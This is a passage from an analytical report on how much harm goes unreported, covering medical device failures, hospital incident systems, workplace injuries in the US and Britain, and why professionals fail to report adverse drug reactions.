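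GAO sent questionnaires to 2,038 community hospitals with at least 50 beds, and 1,651 returned at least one. Staff answered questions about one of ten kinds of device, such as heart valves, infusion pumps and anaesthesia machines, and described a significant problem they had had with it in 1984. If they had told anyone outside the hospital, GAO asked that organization what it had done with the information, and followed each report until it reached FDA or went no further. Counting one problem per hospital, GAO estimated that the answers represented 1,175 problems across all such hospitals, with a 95% interval from 1,060 to 1,290.

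Hospitals had reported 593 of these problems, or about 51%, to an outside organization. About a quarter of those reached a manufacturer's central file, which amounts to 12% of all the problems. FDA had less than 1% of all the problems in its files.

Hospital staff made 83% of their outside reports orally. More than half of the reports meant for manufacturers went only to regional offices, and others went to independent distributors who did not always pass them on. More than half of the staff did not know they could report to the FDA.

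In most drug studies, severe reactions are reported more often than mild ones, but GAO found the opposite for devices. Hospitals were less likely to report a problem to anyone outside the hospital if it had injured a patient, and the one problem associated with a death went unreported. A warranty or service contract almost doubled the chance of a report. This suggests that many reports were repair requests, which staff would have made whether or not anyone had been hurt.

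The 1% figure can't be generalized to all devices, because GAO chose these ten based on a panel of experts' expectation that they would cause trouble. The study also counted only problems that staff had noticed, remembered and considered significant. FDA was probably even less likely to hear about the rest, so the true reported share for these ten devices may have been even lower. However, Chelimsky acknowledged that FDA doesn't need to hear about every problem to act. Only 9% of the problems counted involved an injury, though another 37% could have led to serious injury or death.

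### How far later rules changed the picture

The study describes a system in which almost nobody had a legal duty to report. FDA's rule for manufacturers took effect on 13 December 1984, near the end of the year GAO asked about. The rule could only improve the last step, reporting from manufacturers to FDA. Even if manufacturers had forwarded every problem in their central files, FDA would have learned of only 12% of all device problems, so GAO expected only a slight improvement.

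Many manufacturers don't seem to have complied at first. GAO's *Medical Devices* (1989) found that in any given year since 1985, only about 25% of the manufacturers that FDA expected to report had done so. Some of the others may have had nothing to report, and GAO could not measure compliance accurately. GAO's *Examination of Selected Medical Device Recall Cases* found that almost half of the class I recalls it examined, the most serious kind, had no associated device report. FDA and the manufacturers must have learned of those dangers in other ways, such as factory inspections.

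In 1990, Congress extended the reporting requirement to hospitals and distributors, and the hospital rules took effect in November 1991. GAO's *Medical Device Reporting* (1997) found that manufacturers sent FDA almost four times as many reports in fiscal years 1991 to 1994 as in the four years before. But GAO concluded that the system still gave no early warning of dangerous devices, because FDA did not systematically make sure that anyone dealt with the reported problems.

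The FDA now receives more than a million device reports a year, so the 1986 figure is no longer a reasonable estimate for deaths and serious injuries. But the growth in reports doesn't provide a new estimate, because hospitals use far more devices than they did in 1984 and none of these counts includes the failures that staff saw but didn't report.

Surveys of health professionals suggest that much device-related harm still goes unreported. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of knowledge, attitude, and practice survey* combined studies of several thousand people and found that about 45% had come across harm related to a device, while about 17% had ever reported any. If everyone who had reported such harm had also come across it, about six in ten of those who had come across it had never reported any. The share of events that went unreported is probably higher, since people who reported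 one event may not have reported others. Results varied enormously between studies, so these averages are only a rough guide.

Hospitals don't have to report device malfunctions to anyone, but malfunctions made up about 65% of the 4.4 million manufacturer reports that the FDA received between September 2019 and December 2022. Manufacturers must have learned about many of these from customers who complained voluntarily. The number of reports about a device may therefore depend heavily on how often its users want a repair or a refund.

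### Late reports

Everhart, Karaca-Mandic and colleagues (2025), in *Late adverse event reporting from medical device manufacturers*, studied those 4.4 million reports to see how many met the 30-day deadline. They compared the date on which each manufacturer said it had learned of the event with the date on which FDA received the report. BMJ Group's *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns*, the publisher's summary of the study, gives the results:

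- 71% arrived within 30 days
- 4.5% arrived after 31 to 180 days
- 9.1% arrived after more than 180 days
- 15.5% had missing or invalid dates.

About 600,000 reports were definitely late, which is 16% of those with valid dates. The summary says over 1.2 million missed the deadline, but more than half of these have no usable dates, and some may have been on time. Healthcare Purchasing News' *About One Third of Medical Device Adverse Events* (2025) quotes a more careful description of the 1.2 million, that they were "not demonstrably submitted to the FDA within the regulatory deadline". Missing information is a wider problem in MAUDE, and *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* describes extensive gaps in reports on AI-enabled devices.

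Two thirds of the late reports took more than six months, so a manufacturer needing another week or two to check the facts can explain few of them. The late reports included 1,004 reports of deaths, at least 7% of all the death reports in the study. Among reports with valid dates, 22.4% of those for devices in FDA's highest risk class were late, compared with 6.9% for the lowest class.

Three manufacturers and 13 devices accounted for more than half of the late reports, and the devices with many late reports included infusion pumps and glucose monitors. Late reporting may therefore hardly affect the counts for most devices, but it could make the counts for a few seriously misleading. If a pump develops a fault in January and the manufacturer sends most of its reports in September, the pump looks safe in spring and seems to get suddenly worse in autumn, perhaps after the manufacturer has fixed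 the fault.

The study probably understates the full delay. It measures from the date the manufacturer learned of the event, which may be long after the nurse did, and manufacturers supply that date themselves. The study also selected reports by arrival date, so an injury that a manufacturer learned of in 2021 and still hadn't reported at the end of 2022 isn't in the data. Until a late report arrives, FDA can't know whether it will ever come.

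### Reports that the public could not see

From 1997 to 2019, FDA's alternative summary reporting programme kept certain events out of MAUDE. Manufacturers could apply for an exemption that let them send FDA a quarterly summary of these events instead of a separate report for each one. Jeff Shuren, who ran FDA's device centre, explains in *Statement on agency's efforts to increase transparency in medical device reporting* that the exemptions covered well-known risks of particular devices, often ones already described in the labelling. He said the summaries let staff concentrate on new and poorly understood dangers. FDA granted 108 exemptions.

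That is a sensible way to save reviewers' time, but it does not require secrecy. KFF Health News' *FDA To End Program That Hid Millions Of Reports* says that the programme had collected 1.1 million reports since 2016, and that even a recent FDA commissioner had not known it existed. The old data that FDA published in June 2019 contained more than 6 million reports, according to ICIJ's *FDA releases vast trove of hidden medical device injury and malfunction reports*.

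Surgical staplers show how misleading the public database could be. KFF Health News' *Five Things We Found In The FDA's Hidden Device Database* contrasts 84 public reports of stapler harm with nearly 10,000 stapler reports in the summaries. If the two figures cover the same period, a surgeon who searched MAUDE would have found less than 1% of the stapler reports the FDA had. Most of the hidden reports may have described misfires rather than injuries, so the gap for injuries alone could be smaller. But a stapler that fails to seal tissue can cause serious bleeding or infection, and a surgeon choosing between models would want to know how often each one fails. In 2019 an FDA advisory panel recommended moving staplers into a higher risk class.

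FDA had received reports of these events, so they were not underreported in the usual sense. It had reports of a much larger share of stapler events than anyone could find in MAUDE. Anyone who estimates underreporting from public data can't distinguish an event that a manufacturer concealed from one that FDA received but did not publish.

FDA partly opened the programme in 2017 by requiring a "companion" report in MAUDE that gave the total number of events in each summary. According to RAPS's *FDA to End Alternative Summary Reporting*, FDA still accepted more than 190,000 injury reports through the programme in the first nine months of 2018. FDA maintained that the data since 2017 were in MAUDE, apart from separate spreadsheets on silicone breast implants. But anyone counting MAUDE entries would have counted each companion report once, however many injuries it covered.

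Researchers can still undercount malfunctions in the same way. Since 2018, eligible manufacturers have been able to report many of them in quarterly summaries under a successor programme. These summaries are public, and manufacturers can't use them for deaths or serious injuries. But one MAUDE entry can represent many malfunctions, so a manufacturer that switches to summaries will appear to have fewer problems unless researchers add up the totals in each summary.

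### What hospital incident systems miss

GAO started with problems that hospital staff remembered, so it missed harm that staff never noticed or never thought of as a problem. HHS OIG has twice measured how much harm is missed this way, although it looked at patient harm of all kinds rather than device failures specifically. None of the harm in its later study fell under the federal rule for reporting device injuries.

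HHS OIG's *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012) began with a random sample of 780 Medicare patients who left hospital in October 2008. Reviewers first picked out patients who had a diagnosis that was not present on admission, returned to hospital within 30 days, or had clues to possible harm in their records, which nurses looked for with a version of the trigger tool. Physicians then read the resulting 420 cases in full.

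The physicians found 302 harm events. They classed 128 as "adverse events", most of which prolonged the hospital stay, caused permanent harm, required life-sustaining treatment or contributed to death. Events on two official lists of serious hospital harms also qualified as adverse events. The other 174 harm events were "temporary harm", which needed treatment but did no lasting damage. Events counted whether or not they were preventable or anyone's fault.

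This kind of review finds unreported harm because staff document a patient's care whether or not they think anything has gone wrong. For example, the physicians found 24 cases in which patients had received too much intravenous fluid, none of which was in an incident system. A doctor who treats the resulting symptoms will normally record the treatment, even if nobody thinks to file an incident report.

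HHS OIG then asked the hospitals whether each event was in their incident systems. It did the same check for its 2025 report on patients from October 2018.

| | 2012 report | 2025 report |
|---|---|---|
| Patients sampled | 780 | 770 |
| Harm events found | 302 | 299 |
| Events the hospitals answered for | 293 | 266 |
| Captured by the hospital's systems | 40 (14%) | 94 (35%) |
| Not captured | 253 (86%) | 49% |
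| Unclear | none | 16% |

HHS OIG says that the drop in the share of events hospitals missed, from 86% in the first study to 49% in the second, suggests improvement. That comparison is a little generous because it counts unclear events as captured. Those events may be unclear because hospitals were answering in 2023 about patients they had treated in 2018. The share known to be captured rose from 14% to 35%. Even 35% is well above the first study's 95% interval of 10% to 18%, so chance is unlikely to explain the rise.

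It is less clear that staff became more willing to report. The first study asked about incident reporting systems, including specialized ones such as infection logs, while the second asked about incident reporting "or other surveillance systems". According to Fierce Healthcare, reviews of medical records had flagged 54% of the events captured in the second study. In the first study, staff had noticed 24 of the 40 captured events during routine care. Without the flagged events, the second study's capture rate falls to about 43 of 266, or 16%, almost the same as the earlier 14%. This calculation is rough because a few of the events in the first study also came from record checks, and staff may have reported some of the flagged events anyway. But it suggests that much of the improvement came from hospitals searching their own records, a form of active surveillance, rather than from more staff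 reports.

Severity made no clear difference to whether staff reported an event in either study. In the first, hospitals captured 12.9% of adverse events and 14.2% of temporary harm. Staff had reported only 2 of the 18 events that killed or permanently disabled a patient. The unreported events included four deaths from excessive bleeding after treatment with blood thinners. Staff had reported all five falls that caused injuries. A fall happens at a particular moment and hospitals train staff to report it, whereas bleeding or an infection can look like part of the illness.

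Facilities can fail to report even recognizable events to the authorities. HHS OIG's *Adverse Events*, an overview of its work, lists a 2025 finding that nursing homes failed to report 43% of the falls that left their Medicare residents hospitalized with major injuries.

In both studies, hospitals rarely made the reports that state rules required. In the first, the rules covered 35 of the 293 events, and hospitals reported 3. In the second, HHS OIG checked only the 94 events that hospitals had captured. State rules covered 8 of them, and hospitals had reported one. Hospitals did better with infections that Medicare required them to report to a national network, reporting 4 of 9. These numbers are small, and including reportable events that hospitals had not captured would probably lower the share reported in the second study. The numbers provide no evidence that the improvement inside hospitals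 extended to state reporting.

Two of the seven events missing from the state systems had contributed to a patient's death. In one, a patient with dying intestinal tissue had waited five days for surgery. The hospital had recorded the event in its own system, but staff could not tell HHS OIG whether the hospital had reported it to the state.

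## How many workplace injuries go unreported where reporting is compulsory?

Employers in the United States and Britain must by law report serious injuries among their workers. Researchers can often check whether they do, because an injured worker may also appear in a hospital file, a compensation claim or a household survey. Most of these checks suggest that employers report between a quarter and a half of the injuries they should. Small firms report a much smaller share than large ones, so the reports also distort the picture of where work is most dangerous.

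### Two duties for American employers

Many US employers must keep a log of work-related injuries and illnesses. Every year the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) collects these records from a sample of employers to estimate a national total. According to Claims Journal's *Employer-Reported Workplace Injuries, Illnesses Fell to Lowest Level Since 2003* (2026), private employers recorded 2.4 million cases in 2025, or 2.3 per 100 full-time workers. That was 3% fewer than in 2024 and the lowest number since the series began in 2003.

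BLS called the changes it described statistically significant, but significance tests account only for the error from surveying a sample of employers instead of all of them. If employers had recorded 50% of injuries in 2024 and 48.5% in 2025, the recorded total would have fallen by the same 3% with no change in the actual number of injuries.

Many employers do not keep accurate injury logs. Reilly, Wang and Rosenman (2022), in *Evaluation of the characteristics of workers injured on the job requiring hospitalization*, cite a study in Washington state in which 90% of employers failed to record injuries correctly for the Bureau of Labor Statistics survey. In another study, covering four states, fewer than half of the employers who had to keep a log did so. Some workplaces must also send a yearly injury summary to the federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA). The Government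 Accountability Office estimated that this rule covered 451,000 workplaces for 2016 and that employers sent summaries for 35% of them. The share rose to about 42% the next year.

A separate duty covers severe injuries. Since January 2015, employers have had to tell OSHA within 24 hours if a work injury puts a worker in hospital or causes an amputation or the loss of an eye. They must report a death within eight hours.

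### What the BLS survey misses

*How Much Work-Related Injury and Illness is Missed* (Rosenman, Kalush and colleagues, 2006) matched the BLS survey's Michigan cases from 1999 to 2001 with other state databases, including workers' compensation claims and reports of occupational disease. For people who missed more than seven days of work, the combined databases held 79,400 cases and BLS had 30,800, or 39%, according to HealthDay's *U.S. Job Injury Stats Miss Most Cases* (2006). The total leaves out cases that none of the databases recorded, so the true share could be lower.

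The researchers then used capture-recapture to estimate how many cases were missing from every database. Ergoweb's *Bureau of Labor Statistics Annual Survey of Work Related Injury/Illness Way Off* reports an estimated total of 869,034 cases a year, of which the survey counted 281,567, or 32%. On that estimate, about one in five Michigan workers had a work-related injury or illness each year, compared with the one in fifteen implied by the BLS figures.

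Boden and Ozonoff (2008) linked the BLS survey to compensation claims in six states for 1998 to 2002. *Analyzing Workers’ Compensation Claims and Payments*, a later paper on insurance data, summarizes a six-state study that appears to be this one. According to that summary, the BLS survey missed almost 340,000 injuries that caused lost work time, the compensation systems missed more than 180,000, and about 69,000 of these were missing from both. By subtraction, about 270,000 injuries appeared only in the claims and about 110,000 only in the survey.

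Marcum, Chin and colleagues (2017), in *Self-Reported Work-Related Injury or Illness*, report that estimates of the gap range from 20% to 70% of the cases found in compensation records. They point out that those records are also incomplete.

### Why compensation claims are an imperfect check

Employers were not always required to record an injury that appears in the claims but not in the survey. A worker may file a claim after the employer has answered the survey, or state law may compensate an injury that federal rules don't count. Boden's sensitivity analysis of Californian data, *Capture-Recapture Estimates of Nonfatal Workplace Injuries and Illnesses*, attributes some of the uncertainty to differences between the populations that the two sources cover and to errors in linking records, which can hide matches. Both problems can make the gap look too large.

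Boden's third reason is that the two sources probably depend on each other, which can make the gap look too small. An injury that a worker tells nobody about appears in neither the employer's log nor the compensation claims. Suppose 1,000 workers are injured and 300 of them keep quiet. Employers log 70% of the other 700 injuries, and 80% of the 700 lead to claims. If logging and claiming are otherwise independent, 490 injuries are in the logs, 560 are in the claims and 392 are in both. Capture-recapture then gives a total of 700, which leaves out the 300 undisclosed injuries. The estimated reported share is therefore 70%, which is the share of disclosed injuries that employers log, while the true share of all injuries is 49%.

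The size of these errors varies by state and by study, and the 32% from Michigan describes injuries from a quarter of a century ago, so it is not a reliable multiplier for today's national total. But even in the comparisons most favorable to the survey, it misses a fifth of the cases.

### Severe injuries

An injury that puts a worker in hospital is harder to overlook, so the 2015 rule is a better test of whether employers obey a duty to report. Business Insurance's *OSHA says injury report tally falls short in first year* reports that OSHA projected 12,000 reports in the first year and received 10,388. According to the Department of Labor Office of Inspector General (2018), OSHA's head at the time later estimated that perhaps 50% or more of severe injuries had gone unreported. That would mean at least 20,000 severe injuries in the first year, including both reported and unreported ones.

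Reporting does not seem to have increased as employers had more time to learn about the rule. The inspector general counted 23,282 severe injury reports from January 2015 to April 2017. If that count covers the same states as OSHA's, employers filed about 870 reports a month in the first year and 810 a month after that.

Reilly and colleagues checked whether employers in Michigan followed the rule by comparing their reports with hospital records. All 134 hospitals in the state must send records of work-related stays to a state surveillance programme. The researchers matched these with employers' reports by the worker's name, the company, the date and the type of injury. They found 2,887 workers who were hospitalized between 2016 and 2018. Employers had reported 1,260 of them, or 43.6%.

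That percentage is best read as an upper limit, because it leaves out workers on neither list. The hospital programme missed 649 of the 1,260 workers that employers reported, so it probably also missed many that employers didn't report. Employers had reported only 611, or 27%, of the 2,238 workers in the hospital records. If being on one list didn't affect a worker's chance of being on the other, the true total is about 4,600 workers, of whom employers reported 27%.

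The true reporting rate may be even lower than 27%. Hospitals mostly identified work injuries by whether workers' compensation was expected to pay, and an employer who accepts a compensation claim is probably more likely to tell OSHA as well. Missed matches would instead make the 27% figure too low, although the researchers allowed for misspellings and for companies with more than one name.

Unreported injuries often happened at workplaces that were still dangerous. State inspectors used the hospital records to visit 130 workplaces whose employers had reported nothing, choosing cases where the cause looked correctable. The hazard behind the injury was still there at 66 of them. In one case, a roofer fell 22 feet onto a concrete driveway and broke a leg. When inspectors arrived 181 days later, the company still had no guardrails, nets or harnesses for work on steep roofs.

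### Britain's household survey

Regulations known as RIDDOR require British employers to report deaths, certain injuries such as amputations and most broken bones, and any other injury that keeps someone from their usual work for more than seven days. The reports go to the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) and other authorities. HSE compares them with the Labour Force Survey, which covers about 31,000 households a quarter. Once a year, interviewers ask people whether they have been injured at work in the past 12 months. The survey therefore includes injuries that workers never mentioned to their employer, which a comparison with compensation claims would miss.

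HSE's latest official estimate, in its *RIDDOR Background Quality Report* (2025), is that employers report around half of the non-fatal injuries to employees that they are required to report. HSE estimates that 124,000 workers had injuries that kept them off work for more than seven days in 2024/25, and employers reported 59,219 injuries. That is 48%, but the two figures don't cover quite the same injuries. The 124,000 includes self-employed people, which pushes the percentage down, while the 59,219 includes people with broken bones who were back at work within a week, which pushes it up.

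The survey also depends on what people remember, and HSE's *Data Sources* (2025) says falling response rates have made its estimates less precise. A study in Liverpool avoided some of these problems. HSE's *An investigation of reporting of workplace accidents under RIDDOR* describes how researchers matched people treated at a large hospital with the reports HSE had received, and followed them up to find out how long they were off work. According to EHS Today's *U.K.: Research Points to Injury Underreporting* (2007), employers had reported 30% of the injuries among the 581 workers interviewed.

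One hospital can't represent the country, but there is a reason to expect matching to give a lower figure. When HSE divides one total by another, a report of an injury that didn't qualify can make up for a missing report of one that did. HSE's *Consultation on proposals for The Reporting of Injuries, Diseases and Dangerous Occurrences* (2026) says that 7,742 reports of all kinds, or 8.2%, did not meet the criteria in 2024/25. In Michigan, Reilly and colleagues discarded 257 employer reports, about a sixth of the total, for similar reasons. Some described heart attacks or car crashes, and others emergency department visits without an overnight stay.

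HSE wants to reduce both missing and unnecessary reports by clarifying terms such as "work-related". The Trades Union Congress objects in its *Consultation on proposals for the Reporting of Injuries, Diseases and Dangerous Occurrences* that missing reports should be the main concern. The numbers support the unions, since about 65,000 injury reports were missing in 2024/25, roughly eight for every unnecessary one.

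Employers' reports and the household survey can also show different trends in injuries. HSE describes a downward trend in the rate of injuries that employers report, but the rate that workers describe in the survey was close to its 2018/19 level for the three years up to 2024/25. *Workplace injuries and ill health cost Great Britain £24.6bn a year* (Ingham, 2026) gives figures for 2025/26 that continue the pattern. Employers reported 58,298 injuries, slightly fewer than the year before, while the survey estimate rose from 680,000 to 688,000. The survey includes minor injuries and has a margin of error, so the difference doesn't prove that employers are reporting a smaller share of injuries, but it does make the fall in reports weak evidence that work is getting safer.

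### What a legal duty achieves

The share of injuries reported, a quarter to a half, is far above the median of 6% for drug reactions. Much of that difference probably comes from factors other than the law. An injury from falling off a roof has a more obvious cause than most drug reactions. The duties described here also mostly cover injuries serious enough to involve a hospital stay, a broken bone or a week off work, while the drug studies include many mild reactions. For serious reactions in general practice, the median share reported was 20%. The methods also differ, because the British estimate of a half compares two totals, while most of the drug studies looked for individual cases. When the Liverpool researchers looked for individual injuries, they found that 30% had been reported.

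Some compulsory systems capture a smaller share of cases than voluntary ones. Swiss health professionals are legally required to report drug reactions, but they reported only 3% to 12% of the hospital admissions these reactions caused, while voluntary reports at the cancer hospital in Hebei captured roughly 16% to 27% of reactions. In Brazil, failing to notify the authorities of a work-related injury or illness is a crime, yet *Fatal occupational accidents in Brazil* cites estimates that the authorities are notified of only one in ten diagnosed conditions. Boden and Ozonoff cite a 1998 Dutch study in which employers had reported 35.6% of workplace injuries to the government.

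A change in the reporting law for one kind of event is better evidence than a comparison between countries. Before Michigan adopted the new rule in September 2015, employers there had to report hospital stays to OSHA only if a single incident put at least three workers in hospital. Such incidents are rare, so the reported share of all hospitalized workers must have been close to zero. In the first full year under the rule, employers reported 370 people. Michaels (2016), in *Year One of OSHA’s Severe Injury Reporting Program*, writes that when OSHA investigated a death, it had often found a history of serious injuries at the same workplace. The duty to report gave OSHA thousands of reports a year that it would not otherwise have had.

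The duty has done less to close the remaining gap. In Michigan, the percentage that employers reported rose from 42% in 2016 to 45% in 2018, which could be chance. In Britain, a minister told Parliament that the best estimate of underreporting was 50% (Hansard, 1989), and the estimate is still around half. Since 1989, HSE has moved reporting online, simplified the rules and dropped the requirement to report absences of four to seven days. The rules now cover a different set of injuries, so the two estimates are only roughly comparable, but there is no sign of a large improvement.

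Deaths are the exception in Britain, where HSE believes it knows of almost all fatal work accidents within its remit. Investigators look into every death, and statisticians check several sources, so the count doesn't depend on employers' reports alone. Elsewhere, official figures have missed many deaths. *Accuracy of fatal occupational injury registration in a high-income country* cites a comparison with Australian coroners' records from 1989 to 1992, in which safety authorities' statistics covered 35% of deaths from work injuries.

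Compulsory reporting also covers only the injuries specified in law. British employers reported 58,298 injuries in 2025/26, about 8% of the 688,000 in the household survey. The share is low mostly because the law doesn't require employers to report injuries that cause shorter absences. If employers reported every injury they are required to, the number of reports would roughly double but still cover less than a fifth of injuries.

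### How uneven reporting misranks employers

Injury reports can mislead a regulator about which workplaces are most dangerous, because some employers report a larger share of their injuries than others. Among the Michigan workers in the hospital records, employers with at least 250 staff had reported 48% of the injuries, those with 11 to 249 staff 32%, and those with 10 or fewer 18%. If a firm in the largest group and one in the smallest had the same true injury rate, the large firm's reported rate would therefore be 2.7 times as high. Company size was unknown in about a fifth of cases, and employers had reported few of these. If most of them were at small firms, the gap is wider still.

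Differences between industries are larger. The table uses the counts from Reilly and colleagues for 2016 to 2018.

| Industry | Workers reported by employers | Workers in hospital records | On both lists | Share of hospital cases that employers reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing | 459 | 490 | 240 | 49% |
| Public administration | 86 | 75 | 31 | 41% |
| Construction | 215 | 464 | 116 | 25% |
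| Accommodation and food | 22 | 94 | 10 | 11% |
| Agriculture, forestry, fishing | 10 | 117 | 5 | 4% |

Employers reported more than twice as many hospitalized workers in manufacturing as in construction, but the hospital records show almost equal numbers. Employers also reported nearly nine times as many cases in public administration as in agriculture, although the hospital records contain more farm workers than public employees. Hospitals missed cases as well, and combining the lists gives about 130 workers for public administration and 122 for agriculture. Dividing the employer reports by the number of people in each industry wouldn't correct the ranking, because the counts would still leave out the unreported cases.

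The same pattern appears in Britain. In Liverpool, local and central government had the highest reporting rate, while catering and distribution had some of the lowest. In the 1989 answer, the minister named agriculture, construction and services as the sectors where underreporting appeared worst.

The type of injury made less difference in Michigan. Employers had reported 38% of the crushing injuries in the hospital records, 31% of burns, 27% of fractures and 25% of head injuries. Reilly and colleagues single out head injuries as significantly underreported, measured against both lists combined. That result may partly reflect a more thorough search, since the state programme reviewed the medical records of patients with skull fractures regardless of who was paying. Severity mattered a little. Workers whose injuries had been reported by their employers spent an average of 5.6 days in hospital,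 compared with 4.3 days for the others.

Injuries to workers in insecure jobs are also more likely to go unreported. In Sweden, Kreshpaj and colleagues estimated that 22.6% of injuries to people in precarious jobs were missing from both the national register and the insurer's records, compared with 15% for people in standard jobs. The missing share rose steadily as jobs became less secure, so an industry that relies on temporary staff may look safer than it is.

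## Why do events go unreported, and what raises reporting?

For an event to reach a regulator, someone has to notice it, connect it with the product or the job, know how to report it, and decide to do so. The chances of completing each step multiply, so if each is 60%, only 13% of events reach the regulator. A campaign that made one step certain would raise that share to just 22%.

### Events that nobody notices

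Some harm passes without anyone seeing it as an event, as with the hospital patients who received too much intravenous fluid.

Collisions between aircraft and birds are a simpler example. Pilots are more likely to notice hitting a goose than a swallow. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) collects reports of these collisions, which it calls wildlife strikes. According to its *Wildlife Strikes to Civil Aircraft in the United States, 1990–2024* (2025), the average mass of the birds identified in the reports fell from 0.76 kg in 2000 to 0.27 kg in 2024. The FAA attributes the fall to pilots and airports now documenting many small birds that used to go unrecorded. Populations of most large birds grew over roughly the same period, so the fall was not simply due to pilots encountering smaller birds.

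### The reasons health professionals give

Health professionals who notice a possible drug reaction have many reasons for not reporting it. *Factors Associated with Underreporting of Adverse Drug Reactions by Health Care Professionals* (García-Abeijon, Costa and colleagues, 2023) reviews 65 studies of these reasons, mostly surveys, from 36 countries. It groups the reasons using an expanded version of Inman's "seven deadly sins" of non-reporting, a scheme from 1976.

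| Reason for not reporting | Studies that mention it | Average share of respondents who gave it |
|---|---|---|
| Not knowing what, how or where to report ("ignorance") | 86% | 38% |
| Lack of time or interest, or putting it off ("lethargy") | 85% | 33% |
| Belief that drugs on the market are safe or their serious reactions already known | 46% | 29% |
| Fear of looking foolish over a mere suspicion | 45% | 27% |
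| Doubt that anyone can be sure the drug was responsible | 34% | 34% |
| No report form at hand | 34% | 37% |
| Fear of a lawsuit | 29% | 20% |
| Belief that one report makes no difference | 28% | 24% |
| No feedback on earlier reports | 9% | 29% |

The review's abstract ranks the reasons by the first column, the number of studies in which each reason appears. A reason can appear in many studies just because many questionnaires ask about it. The shares of respondents who gave each reason are much closer together, with no single reason dominating, and the lack of a form seems to matter nearly as much as ignorance.

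Several of the answers concern whether the drug caused the harm. Regulators ask for suspicions because they can compare many doubtful cases, but a doctor who waits for certainty will rarely report. Doctors have some reason for doubt. The Institute of Medicine's *Vaccine Safety Forum* (1997), a summary of two workshops, cites an FDA study of deaths reported to VAERS, the US vaccine reporting system. In nearly a quarter of them, the final cause of death differed significantly from the one in the report. But a CDC study found that nearly 90% of reports of Guillain-Barré syndrome were accurate.

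Some respondents did not know where to send a report, and others thought they should report only serious or unexpected reactions. Time is a problem even for doctors who know the rules. A physician at the vaccine workshop said that most paediatricians lack the time for long forms, and suggested giving parents two cards to send in themselves, one for immediate reactions and one for chronic ones. A manufacturer's representative wanted the form to ask only about the conditions of most concern. A CDC representative objected that VAERS could then no longer detect reactions that nobody had thought of.

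Surveys probably mismeasure how much each obstacle matters. A doctor who never recognized a reaction can't explain why it went unreported, so the answers almost entirely omit failures to recognize reactions. None of the 65 studies described the people who didn't respond, and professionals who ignore report forms may well ignore questionnaires too. Respondents may also find it easier to admit that they lacked knowledge than that they didn't care.

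Fear of legal trouble appeared in 29 of the 45 studies in the same group's 2009 review, but in only 19 of the 65 in the new one. This drop may not mean that doctors have become less afraid, since the earlier studies came mainly from Europe and the newer ones mostly from Asia and Africa.

### Reports that cost the reporter something

Employers and manufacturers often have more to lose from reporting than an individual doctor does. A report can help an injured person's lawyer show that a company knew about a fault. Insurers that base premiums on past claims will charge an employer more after an injury claim. Customers may avoid a company with a long public list of incidents, and a report may bring an inspector. The company bears these consequences, while much of the benefit of reporting goes to other people.

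Private gain has the opposite effect, as with the hospitals that were more likely to report a faulty device if it was under warranty.

Fear of being sued can deter reporting even when lawsuits are rare. Some participants in the vaccine workshops blamed underreporting on doctors' fear of liability, but according to the Institute of Medicine, very few patients had sued doctors over vaccine injuries since Congress set up a compensation programme in 1986.

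Penalizing a high number of reports increases the incentive not to report. Suppose an employer has 100 injuries a year, reports 50 of them, and faces a fine if it reports more than 40. To get down to 40 by making work safer, it has to prevent 20 injuries, because half of those would have gone unreported anyway. Or it can leave 10 more injuries unreported, which costs nothing unless someone checks. The count falls by 20% either way, but in the second case just as many people get hurt.

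When a smaller share of events is reported, preventing events does even less to lower the number of reports. At the 6% reporting rate typical of drug reactions, a company would have to prevent about 167 events to avoid 10 reports.

Such a penalty would also fall hardest on honest employers. Large firms in Michigan reported a much bigger share of their hospitalized workers than small firms did, so a fine based on reported injury rates would hit a large firm long before an equally dangerous small one.

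A regulator can instead penalize people who fail to report. A consumer representative at the vaccine workshops proposed that doctors who neglect to report deaths, hospital stays and injuries after vaccination should lose the right to give vaccines. This only works if the regulator has another way of finding the events, such as the hospital records that Michigan used. Without one, the regulator can't tell whether a doctor who filed no reports neglected to report an event or had none to report.

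### What trials have tested

*Improving adverse drug event reporting by healthcare professionals* (Shalviri, Mohebbi and colleagues, 2024) reviews attempts to get health professionals to report more adverse drug events. It was written for Cochrane, an organization that publishes systematic reviews of medical evidence. The review includes 15 studies with about 62,000 participants, and eight of the studies were randomized trials. The table gives the number of reports as a multiple of the number under usual practice.

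| Measure | Reports compared with usual practice (95% interval) | Evidence | Certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education session with a reminder card and report form | 3.0 times (1.5 to 5.9) | 5 randomized trials | Low |
| Hospital discharge form with added questions about drug reactions | 2.1 times (1.1 to 3.8) | 1 study | Low |
| Letters or emails | 1.3 times (0.4 to 3.9) | 2 randomized trials | Very low |
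| Packages that included payments and, in one hospital, fines | 4.3 times (0.3 to 56.8) | 2 time series without control groups | Very low |

Education sessions are the best-supported measure. Researchers tested them on doctors and pharmacists in northern Portugal and Spain and followed up for 13 to 16 months. In the review's illustration, reports rise from 80 to 240 per 1,000 practitioners a year, or from about one per practitioner every twelve years to one every four. If 6% of reactions were reported at first, tripling that share to 18% would still leave more than four in five unreported.

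The sessions may have had their largest effect on the reports that regulators need most. Reports of unexpected reactions rose 4.7-fold, and reports about new drugs rose 8.7-fold. The new-drug figure comes from only two trials and has an interval of 3.4 to 22.1.

Shalviri and colleagues rate the certainty as low partly because the results varied widely between trials. In some trials, the groups also differed in how much they reported before the sessions began. The effect may not last. García-Abeijon and colleagues cite studies in which reporting rose after training and then declined, and recommend repeating the training periodically.

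None of the 15 studies counted false reports, so a campaign could have raised reporting partly by adding reactions that the drug did not cause. The education trials provide a partial check. In those trials, reports in which the drug was very likely to blame rose 2.5-fold, compared with 3.0-fold for all reports. The extra reports may therefore have been slightly less likely to describe reactions the drug caused, but the confidence intervals overlap so much that there may be no difference.

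The evidence on money is much weaker. The pooled estimate comes from two studies. One, from China, offered doctors 1% of their salary for reporting and fined them double that amount for missing a reaction. The other, from Spain, combined payments with education and reminder cards. The pooled interval runs from a two-thirds fall in reports to a 57-fold rise, which is too wide to show whether these incentives raise reporting. A third study tried rewards such as a day's leave, an employee-of-the-month award and an extra month's salary. It found about seven times as many reports after a year, but had no control group to rule out other causes.

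### Protection for pilots who report

Aviation regulators have tried to make reporting less risky by protecting the people who do it. CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*, an article by the pilot Gabriel Accascina, describes how the US Aviation Safety Reporting System does this. Accascina once flew through the corner of a restricted zone because another radio call drowned out part of the controller's instruction. The controller told him to remain clear, but he understood that he was cleared to enter.

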